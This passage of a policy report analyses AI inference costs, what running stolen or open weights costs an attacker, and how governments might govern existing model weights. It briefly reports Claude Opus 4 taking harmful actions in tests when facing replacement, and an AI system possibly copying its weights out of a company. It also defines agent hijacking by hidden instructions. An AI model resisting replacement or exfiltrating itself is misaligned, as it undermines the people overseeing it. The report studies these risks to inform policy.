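The figure for competition is the least certain, because it is what remains after dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight ones. The other two have held up fairly well. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the threefold gain from algorithms is close to the rate at which algorithmic progress makes training cheaper.

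The most recent estimate, from Roodman, is higher, at a fall of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, it is based on the cheapest way of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, at different points over three years. A car that fell in price as quickly would go from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

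In their best-known example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates that the price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months. At the average rate, it would have fallen only about 47-fold. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, used different data and found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. None of these figures suggests that the fall has slowed since Gundlach and colleagues stopped collecting prices.

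However, hacking is a different kind of work from answering exam questions. The closest benchmark in *The Price of Progress* is SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software problems. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell 4.7-fold a year on this benchmark, but they had only 13 suitable data points, and the result is also consistent with no fall.

AISI's prices give a rough check on how fast the price of hacking itself is falling. GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated company network as Opus 4.5 had nearly seven months earlier, for $46 instead of $85, which is about a threefold fall per year. On the narrow tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved, the price fell about 2.5-fold in four months, or 15-fold per year. Two pairs of models are too few to establish the rate, and Anthropic probably takes a larger profit than Z.ai, which would explain part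 of the difference. But a yearly fall of three- to fifteen-fold is in line with the broader studies.

### Why the newest results stay expensive

Over the same period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond disappeared when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The trend for record-holders is much less certain than the trend for fixed scores, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders.

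Agents cost more to run because they process such long inputs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia's newest chips then in use could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. If each contained 128,000, as a long programming session might, the same chips could generate only 500 million a second, a fortieth as many. One reason, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is that the model's working record of a long conversation fills the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of it to slower storage.

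That fast memory is also hard to buy. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. In May, Epoch estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch therefore expected the largest models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The demand figure is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small models.

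Supply may be growing faster than that. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index that compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Demand still exceeded supply when Epoch published the estimate.

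A shortage like this affects the frontier much more than a fixed capability. If hardware can run 4.6 times as many agents and better algorithms cut the work per task to a third, the world can do roughly 14 times as many tasks of the same difficulty each year. Chips could stay scarce for years because people keep finding harder uses for them, even as last year's abilities become cheap.

### What it costs someone who has the weights

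All of these studies use market prices. Someone running stolen or downloaded weights pays for hardware instead, and that cost can be very different from the market price.

Some of the difference is profit. Epoch guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. On that guess, a thief with the same chips and number of requests as OpenAI would pay about half the advertised price to run a GPT model.

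A thief is unlikely to have as many requests as a developer, though, and this matters more than the profit. A developer spreads the cost of its chips over thousands of customers. Renting 20 chips to run Kimi K3 costs about $40 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, and a single copy writing 50 tokens a second would produce only 180,000 tokens in that hour. That is about $220 per million tokens, compared with the $4 that Moonshot charges for the smaller Kimi K2.6. Renting 64 chips and keeping 600 copies busy would reduce the cost to about $1.20 per million.

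An attacker can therefore get close to a developer's efficiency by making many attempts at once. An attacker who needs one long chain of reasoning has to pay the high rate or buy access from a company that hosts the model for many customers.

Older chips also raise the cost of running each agent. Nvidia reports that each chip in its GB300 system can run 57.5 agents at once with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, while an H200 can run 1.4. Even if the newer chip cost four times as much to rent, each agent would cost about a tenth as much. The comparison may favor the new chips, which Nvidia wants customers to buy. The test also requires answers to arrive at a set speed, so an attacker who didn't mind waiting could run more agents on an H200.

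People who already own suitable hardware pay only for electricity. According to the earlier estimate, a model on a gaming computer can match the frontier within a year. Such a computer might draw half a kilowatt and run all day for about $2. Criminals can also use other people's machines, as they have done for years to produce cryptocurrency.

The yearly fall in price also works differently for someone with a particular file. That person gains nothing from competition between sellers. Cheaper chips help, as does better software for running the model, but most of the gain from algorithms comes from newer models that do the same job with less computation. To benefit from it, the holder has to switch to a newer open-weight model. Suppose a task costs $1,000 today:

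| Yearly fall in cost | Who would see it | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | Someone who keeps the same weights and rents newer chips | $450 |
| 4.6× | Someone who always switches to the cheapest open-weight model | $47 |
| 5× | A buyer of any model, at the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range | $40 |
| 10× | A buyer of any model, at the high end of that range | $10 |
| 13× | A buyer of any model, at Roodman's rate | $6 |

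A stolen frontier model could therefore remain fairly expensive to run for years. The same capability would still become cheap as long as developers kept publishing newer models that had it. If they stopped, the person's only savings would be those in the first row of the table and any from better software.

The economist Tabarrok argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, partly because closed models are getting cheaper too. This makes sense for a business choosing a supplier, but less sense for a criminal who wants to avoid a closed model's safeguards.

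### What $10,000 buys an attacker

Most criminals could afford hacking runs at current prices. The figures below show how many runs $10,000 would buy, based on costs that AISI calculated from developers' advertised prices. A long run uses all 100 million tokens in an attempt to hack the simulated company network. The narrow tasks are ones that the model always solved.

| Model | Long runs for $10,000 | Narrow tasks for $10,000 |
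|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 118 | 800 |
| GLM-5.2 | 217 | 1,630 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8,400 | 35,700 |

The models are not equally able, since V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as the other two. The figures for the narrow tasks are not quite comparable either, because the one for GLM-5.2 comes from a different set of tasks.

What matters to an attacker is the cost of a success:

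cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

V4-Pro's attempts cost about a seventieth as much as those of Opus 4.5. If it succeeded even a fiftieth as often, it would still cost less per success, provided that failed attempts didn't alert the target. But the low price doesn't help if V4-Pro can't get past a necessary step at all, because then even 8,400 attempts would all fail.

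The runs also look cheap compared with hiring a human expert. At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert's 20 hours on the network attack would cost $2,000, enough for 23 runs with Opus 4.5 or 43 with GLM-5.2. RAND's least capable type of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could afford 21 runs with GLM-5.2. With closed models, access is a much bigger obstacle than price. The same $1,000 would cover 11 runs with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's safeguards should hinder the attacker.

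For this reason, some researchers have begun to worry that the cheaper "middle class" of models may be the greater threat in the long run. In tests by the security company XBOW, reported by CyberScoop in August 2026, GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5 and other models below the frontier still performed very strongly at many hacking tasks.

So far there is little evidence of a surge in attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. A survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, and three months is short. But capable open-weight models were cheap throughout that period, so if attackers are holding back, price is probably not the reason. They may lack the skill to choose a target and profit from access, or they may fear arrest.

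For biological weapons, computing would be an even smaller part of the total cost, because the developers would also have to pay for laboratory work. Halving or doubling a $10,000 bill for a model's advice would hardly affect whether the project was affordable.

### A few answers or millions of them

Running costs matter more when an attacker has to use the model repeatedly. The next table shows four invented cases based on the 64 rented chips and 600 copies of Kimi K3 from earlier, at about $1.20 per million tokens.

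| Use of the model | Tokens | Cost | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exceptionally thorough answer about a weapon | 100 million | $120 | 1 hour |
| Attacks on 1,000 company networks, 100 million tokens each | 100 billion | $120,000 | 39 days |
| Personalised fraud against 10 million people, 20,000 tokens each | 200 billion | $240,000 | 77 days |
| Reading 10,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people for a year | 183 trillion | $220 million | 193 years |

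These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They count reading as if it cost as much as writing, which overstates the cost, especially in the last case, and they assume the model is good enough for each job.

No plausible limit on chips would prevent the first case. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate, and a customer renting 64 chips for an hour looks like any small business. Even if a shortage tripled the rent, the answer would still cost only $360. For harms of this kind, governments have to rely on keeping the capability out of published models, on defences, or on controlling physical materials.

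In the last case, by contrast, a government that wanted to read its citizens' messages in this way would need about 12,000 chips running all year. It could not easily hide them, and export controls might stop it from getting them if its country cannot make its own. Ord's argument works well here and for an attempt to replace thousands of AI researchers with copies of a stolen model.

A well-funded criminal group could carry out the two middle cases, so limits on chips and hosting would slow them more than stop them. Slowing them could still be valuable, because an attacker who takes 39 days to work through 1,000 companies gives the last ones time to learn from the first and install a patch. Attacking them all in one day would take about 2,500 chips, and a cloud company would have more reason to ask who was renting that many. Fraud is harder to slow for long because it can use a less capable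 model. If a model that cost a tenth as much to run were persuasive enough, the whole campaign would cost $24,000.

Whether running costs limit the harm depends on how many times the attacker needs to use the model, which can be far fewer than the number of victims. Some mass harms require using it only once. For example, a criminal who uses the model to find a flaw in a widely used program can write ordinary software to exploit that flaw on a million computers. If that software spreads by itself, the criminal may not need the model again. Fraud by conversation, however, requires using the model for every victim.

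Limits would also have to cover a large part of the computing industry. Much of the world's AI computing power belongs to companies other than the leading developers, and Epoch AI lists work by smaller developers and the hosting of open-weight models among the likely uses of that power. A rule that applied only to the best-known companies would leave out many of the places where someone would run a downloaded model.

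High running costs can also hurt defenders. An attacker needs to find only one exploitable flaw, while a hospital or software company has to look for every flaw in the programs it depends on. At $85 a run, checking 10,000 programs once would cost $850,000, while an attacker might succeed after spending a few hundred dollars. Defenders can share the expense, since one fix protects everyone who installs it. But any measure that made inference more expensive for everyone would raise defenders' bills the most, because their work needs the most tokens.

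## What can be done about weights that already exist

Developers have already trained many models, and no new law can undo that. Governments' remaining options depend on where the weights are. Some weights have never left the company that made them, some belong to models that were once on sale and are now in storage, and the rest are on the computers of people who downloaded them.

| Stock of weights | Who knows it exists | Who can use it | Which law reaches it |
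|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The developer, plus any officials or testers it tells | The developer's staff and chosen partners | California's SB 53 if the model is large enough, and possibly the EU's AI Act |
| Retired closed models | Everyone, though outsiders don't know how many copies there are | The developer, unless it restores access | The same two laws, with larger gaps |
| Downloaded open-weight models | Everyone, but nobody knows who has copies | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Mostly criminal law on misuse, and rules for government buyers |

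### Models that only the developer can use

Developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that the evaluation group METR has estimated that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. A company may also keep a model permanently for its own AI research, and outsiders might never hear of it.

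It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer's staff use. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU, which seems to include internal tools. But the duties for general-purpose models begin only when a company places the model "on the market", which would not normally include purely internal use.

Pistillo thinks such models can still fall under the Act. Under one of its recitals (explanatory notes that guide how courts read it), a model counts as being on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and access to other computers to do much useful work, so most serious internal use would qualify. The European Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

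But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. The Act also excludes models made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing that a company does before putting a model to use. Pistillo thinks research meant to improve a product would not qualify for the science exception, but admits that the boundary is unclear. An American company that kept both the model and its results away from its European staff might avoid the Act altogether.

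California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much clearer. It defines catastrophic risk to include risks from storing or using a frontier model as well as from releasing it. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

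According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers made those summaries confidential and removed the internal assessments from the bill's disclosure requirements. Officials therefore learn about an unreleased model mainly from its developer, and everyone else may learn nothing until the developer releases it.

The law is weakest on theft. A developer must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a thief copied the weights and waited a year to use them, the developer would not have to report the theft during that year. Defenders could use that time to prepare if they knew about the theft, so lawmakers should require a confidential report of any theft of frontier weights.

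### Retired models and Anthropic's promise to keep them

Developers retire models mainly because of the cost of running them. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Storing the weights costs almost nothing, and in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep those of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses significantly in-house from then on.

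Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise to preserve model weights. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. The third reason is safety, because some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the testers left it no other option. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise as going beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

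A stored model is easy to bring back. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to programmers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The main objection to the promise is about security. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that a Claude model is already on sale when somebody discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Anthropic would need to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out of the company. Haggstrom thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise. He also rejects the safety reason for it, arguing that a company that needs a policy to avoid provoking its model should never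 have deployed that model.

For most retired models, this danger is small, because thieves can download something better. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, but the duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Because open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones, the duty will stop applying to many closed models around the time they retire.

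Haggstrom's case is much stronger for a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has. Anthropic's announcement should make an exception for such a model, but it doesn't. But that model is also the one safety researchers would most want to study. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping it in a secure facility with no network connection for a limited time, then deleting it. A thief would have to get into the building, and an AI system on the company's network could not reach the file. Researchers would have to work on site, and the building would need enough chips to run the model.

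The law adds little oversight of old models. California's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and common estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. The EU's rules for general-purpose models become enforceable in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect, a year later than for new ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

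The Biden administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025 would have gone further by barring companies from sending the most advanced closed weights to rival countries. Elsewhere abroad, only companies based in the US or its closest allies could have stored them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting (Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* gives the details).

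### Deleting a model and proving it

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy algorithms since 2019. That year it told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data taken from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the FTC required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete models built from images of its shoppers and to tell outside companies to do the same.

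These orders punished companies for misusing personal data. The FTC's general power covers unfair and deceptive business practices, so it is doubtful that the agency could order a company to destroy a model just for being dangerous. In practice, deletion under these orders means that the company destroys the files it admits to having and swears that there are no others.

An inspector can watch a company wipe or shred a drive but cannot confirm that nobody copied the weights first. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing the amount in a store with the plant's production records. Copying weights, however, leaves the original file unchanged, so a developer could secretly make fifty copies and still show an inspector the same drive.

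Access logs help only if they record every route by which the file could have left. A sworn statement also helps, because an executive who lies in it risks prison and any employee who knows about a hidden copy can report it. Those risks give a large company good reasons to obey, but they don't help with a copy the company doesn't know about.

Even an honest developer may struggle to find everything a deletion order might cover. A popular model runs on thousands of machines, often in other companies' data centres. The developer may also have backups, compressed versions, versions saved during training and smaller models distilled from the original. The order has to specify which of these it covers.

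A developer that stores the weights only in encrypted form from the start can later make every stored copy unreadable by destroying the key. This includes forgotten backups and any encrypted copy that a thief has taken. However, ordinary chips need the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, so a thief who copied them from there would still have a working model.

### Why a halt to training would not freeze the risk

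Even if every company stopped training new models, people would keep finding ways to get more out of the old ones. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) examines techniques for improving a finished model, including giving it tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, letting it plan and check its work, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning it on better examples.

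Researchers have estimated, for each of several techniques that improve an already trained model, how much more compute the original training would have needed to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The estimated gains are now mainly of historical interest, because developers routinely include many of the techniques in new models. They also come from benchmarks on which the techniques did well, and the gains from different techniques can overlap.

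DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, after a final training run that cost about $5.6 million. A month later, it reported that reinforcement learning had raised the V3 base model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, cost $294,000, or about 5% as much as the original run.

Small groups can make large improvements too. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model from Alibaba on just 1,000 worked examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The fine-tuning and a technique that made the model reason for longer together raised its score on the same competition from 8 problems out of 30 to 17. The worked examples came from a Google model, so if a halt to training left the strongest existing models in use, people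 could still use them to improve weaker ones.

Both cases involve mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer and a model may already have most of the knowledge it needs. An old model is less likely to gain an ability that depends on facts it never learned, and the easy improvements would probably run out after some years without new models. But a program can also easily check whether a hack worked, and UK AISI's tests showed how much a larger token budget alone can add. A safety test of a stored or published model therefore shows only the minimum it could later do, and someone should repeat the test as methods improve.

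### What an international agreement could check

The draft agreement from MIRI's technical governance team would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP and ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor its use. The agreement would therefore control existing models mainly through the chips that run them, so inspectors would not have to find every copy of a model's weights.

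Those limits would stop a company from secretly using thousands of copies of an old model for AI research, but they would do much less about a fixed capability. Teaching Kimi K3 dangerous biology with 300 million tokens, the amount used in the longest attack tested in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the limit on further training. The four-bit version of Kimi K3 could fit on 16 H200s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H100s but have more memory. An agreement aimed at this kind of misuse would need to limit memory as well as speed, which would affect many more ordinary businesses.

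Inspectors at a declared facility could also check which models its chips were running. They could compute a hash of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and compare it with a register of approved models. A company would have to register every fine-tuned version, which could mean thousands of entries a year. These checks could provide good evidence that the declared chips ran only approved models, but they wouldn't detect copies on undeclared chips.

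For open weights, governments could at least agree on what developers may publish in future. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US and China would find this easier if both had open-weight models at the frontier, because each would then be giving up something comparable. If the US had none, China could see an American proposal as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. China may also have its own reasons to agree, since it is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

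### The American argument over Chinese models

In August 2025 the Trump administration firmly supported open weights. Michael Kratsios opposed export controls on them and said America needed to offer the best open models for others to build on, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A year later, after Moonshot published Kimi K3, officials were considering ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

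Sharma reports that US officials were weighing two measures against Moonshot and its models. One was to put the company on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before selling it American technology. The other was an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

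None of these measures would remove any existing copies of Kimi K3. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List could make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, and sanctions could reduce its income. Only hosting liability would affect how people use the existing weights, because many users run the model on an American company's servers.

American export law hardly touches published weights either. The 2025 rule on model weights excluded any model that its developer had already published (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). Tech Policy Press notes that the Commerce Department isn't currently enforcing that rule, and that the rule exempted open models because nobody can practically contain a file after publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work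 after the developer has lost control of a model, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious one, since they are physical goods that customs officers can stop.

According to an article in Just Security, export controls on American open-weight models would defeat the purpose of publishing the weights, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

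A ban on downloading foreign weights might not be lawful. Sharma thinks this is why every restriction that Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchases. One obstacle is that American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which courts relied on in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Another is free speech, although Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle still thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

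### What remains once weights are public

#### Companies that host models

Most people who use a large open-weight model don't own the chips to run it, so they pay a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a specialist such as Together AI or Fireworks. These companies can check who their customers are, run classifiers on requests and answers, and close accounts. At least for their own customers, they can restore many of the controls that the developer gave up when it published the weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models partly because the firms that provide access are often better able to act. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* likewise argues that governance should focus on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring, where people use and abuse models.

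If lawmakers make hosting companies liable simply for offering a Chinese model, the companies will stop offering it, and their customers may move to a foreign host or rent chips and run the model themselves. The companies best able to notice misuse would then lose sight of those customers. Fewer customers would leave if the law instead required hosting companies to check customers and monitor for serious misuse. That duty should depend on what a model can do, because a dangerous model is no safer to host if it is American.

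Determined attackers would still get around the duty. Someone who rents bare chips can hide the text from the cloud company, and a host in another country may not check anything. The duty would work best against people with little money or technical skill, who are also the people that capable models help most.

Developers can also put conditions on hosts. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, the model's developer. Moonshot uses this to make money, but a developer could use the same kind of clause to require monitoring. A large company would probably comply because the developer could sue it, but a criminal would ignore the licence.

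#### Limits on chips

Chips are easier to control than files, but some still get past the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market growing faster than the system meant to contain it, and argues that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends combining compute thresholds with controls on access to models. Limits on chips can still slow large-scale use of a big model, but they don't restrict the use of models small enough to run on a personal computer.

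#### Procurement bans and warnings

Governments have the clearest legal authority over what they buy. The annual defence bill passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. This may protect military data and keep officials from relying on an untrusted model, but it doesn't limit what criminals can do with the models.

The same is true of most security warnings. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and says that several write less secure code for some users than for others. Hijacking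 means hiding instructions in a web page or email so that an agent that reads it works for the attacker. A warning is useful to a business, which can avoid that risk by choosing another model, but an attacker benefits from a model that is easy to jailbreak.

Warnings about what a model can do are more useful for preventing misuse. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before the weights did. That was too little time to fix much, but a hospital could at least have checked that its most exposed systems were up to date.

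#### Liability

Courts could make someone pay for the harm a published model contributes to, but it is hard to decide who. The attacker may be unknown, and the developer may be in China. An American hosting company is easy to sue but may have had no reason to suspect its customer. Victims would also have to show that the model made a difference, which is difficult if several other models could have done the same.

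Liability would have more effect on future releases. A developer that expected to pay for foreseeable harm would have a reason to test its model, filter the training data or delay publication, though none of these steps would help with weights that people already have. It might also decide not to publish at all, and small developers and universities could least afford to pay damages. A law could reduce this problem by shielding developers from liability if they had followed an agreed testing standard.

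#### Reviewing weights before publication

Few measures work once weights have been released, so it matters that the American testing framework excludes open-weight models. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press links the exclusion to an industry campaign against a ban on Chinese models. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting open models from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

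### The case for open weights

Restrictions on open-weight models would make it harder for lawful users to keep their data private. Hospitals, law firms and banks can run these models on their own computers without sending private records to an AI company. With a closed model, they have to trust the developer's rules on who sees their data and how long it is kept.

Open weights also protect users from a shutdown like that of Fable 5, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or the US government decides. Foreign governments see the same advantage, and Malaysian officials have described Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control".

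Sharma thinks this independence is only partial. A country may own a copy of the weights and still depend on a Chinese company for chips, cloud service, trained engineers and, above all, the next model. The sovereign AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. So far the dependence is weak, because a ministry can switch to an American model fairly easily. The developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately build on both American and Chinese models.

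Researchers benefit from open weights because they can examine and modify them directly. A university doesn't need a company's permission to test how easily people could remove a model's safeguards, or to look for the parts of the network that hold dangerous knowledge. It can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, which is possible with a closed model only if the developer keeps it available. Some of this research makes future models safer, including studies of how to remove dangerous capabilities in ways that attackers can't easily reverse.

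Open weights also increase competition. Any company with suitable servers can offer the same model, so hosts compete on price, which the Manhattan Institute says pushes prices towards the cost of computing. An essay in Lawfare reported that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose between many models. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, but the figure suggests that a ban would disrupt a lot of ordinary work.

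Many American supporters of open weights also argue that restricting American models would only send users to Chinese ones. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, says that universities, start-ups and governments already rely on open models and would look elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for models no more capable than the Chinese ones, but much less so for a model well ahead of them in hacking or biology, because no Chinese substitute would exist yet and publishing its weights would create the danger.

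Several proposals are meant to keep the benefits while reducing that risk. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to prefer such models when agencies need to run a model themselves. The leading closed developers could also sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

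The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading developers the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks of each one. Some of these could be older models that would otherwise stay in storage. If a better open-weight model is already available, publishing a retired one adds little danger and helps researchers and businesses.

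*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. A reasonable middle course would let developers freely publish models that are weaker than existing open ones, and require independent tests for any that would exceed them in a dangerous ability. If a model failed, the developer could delay its release until defenders had caught up. Most lawful users would lose little from a delay of a few months, although security researchers would lose more. Several major countries would need to adopt the rule, above all China, whose companies publish most of the models that would require testing.
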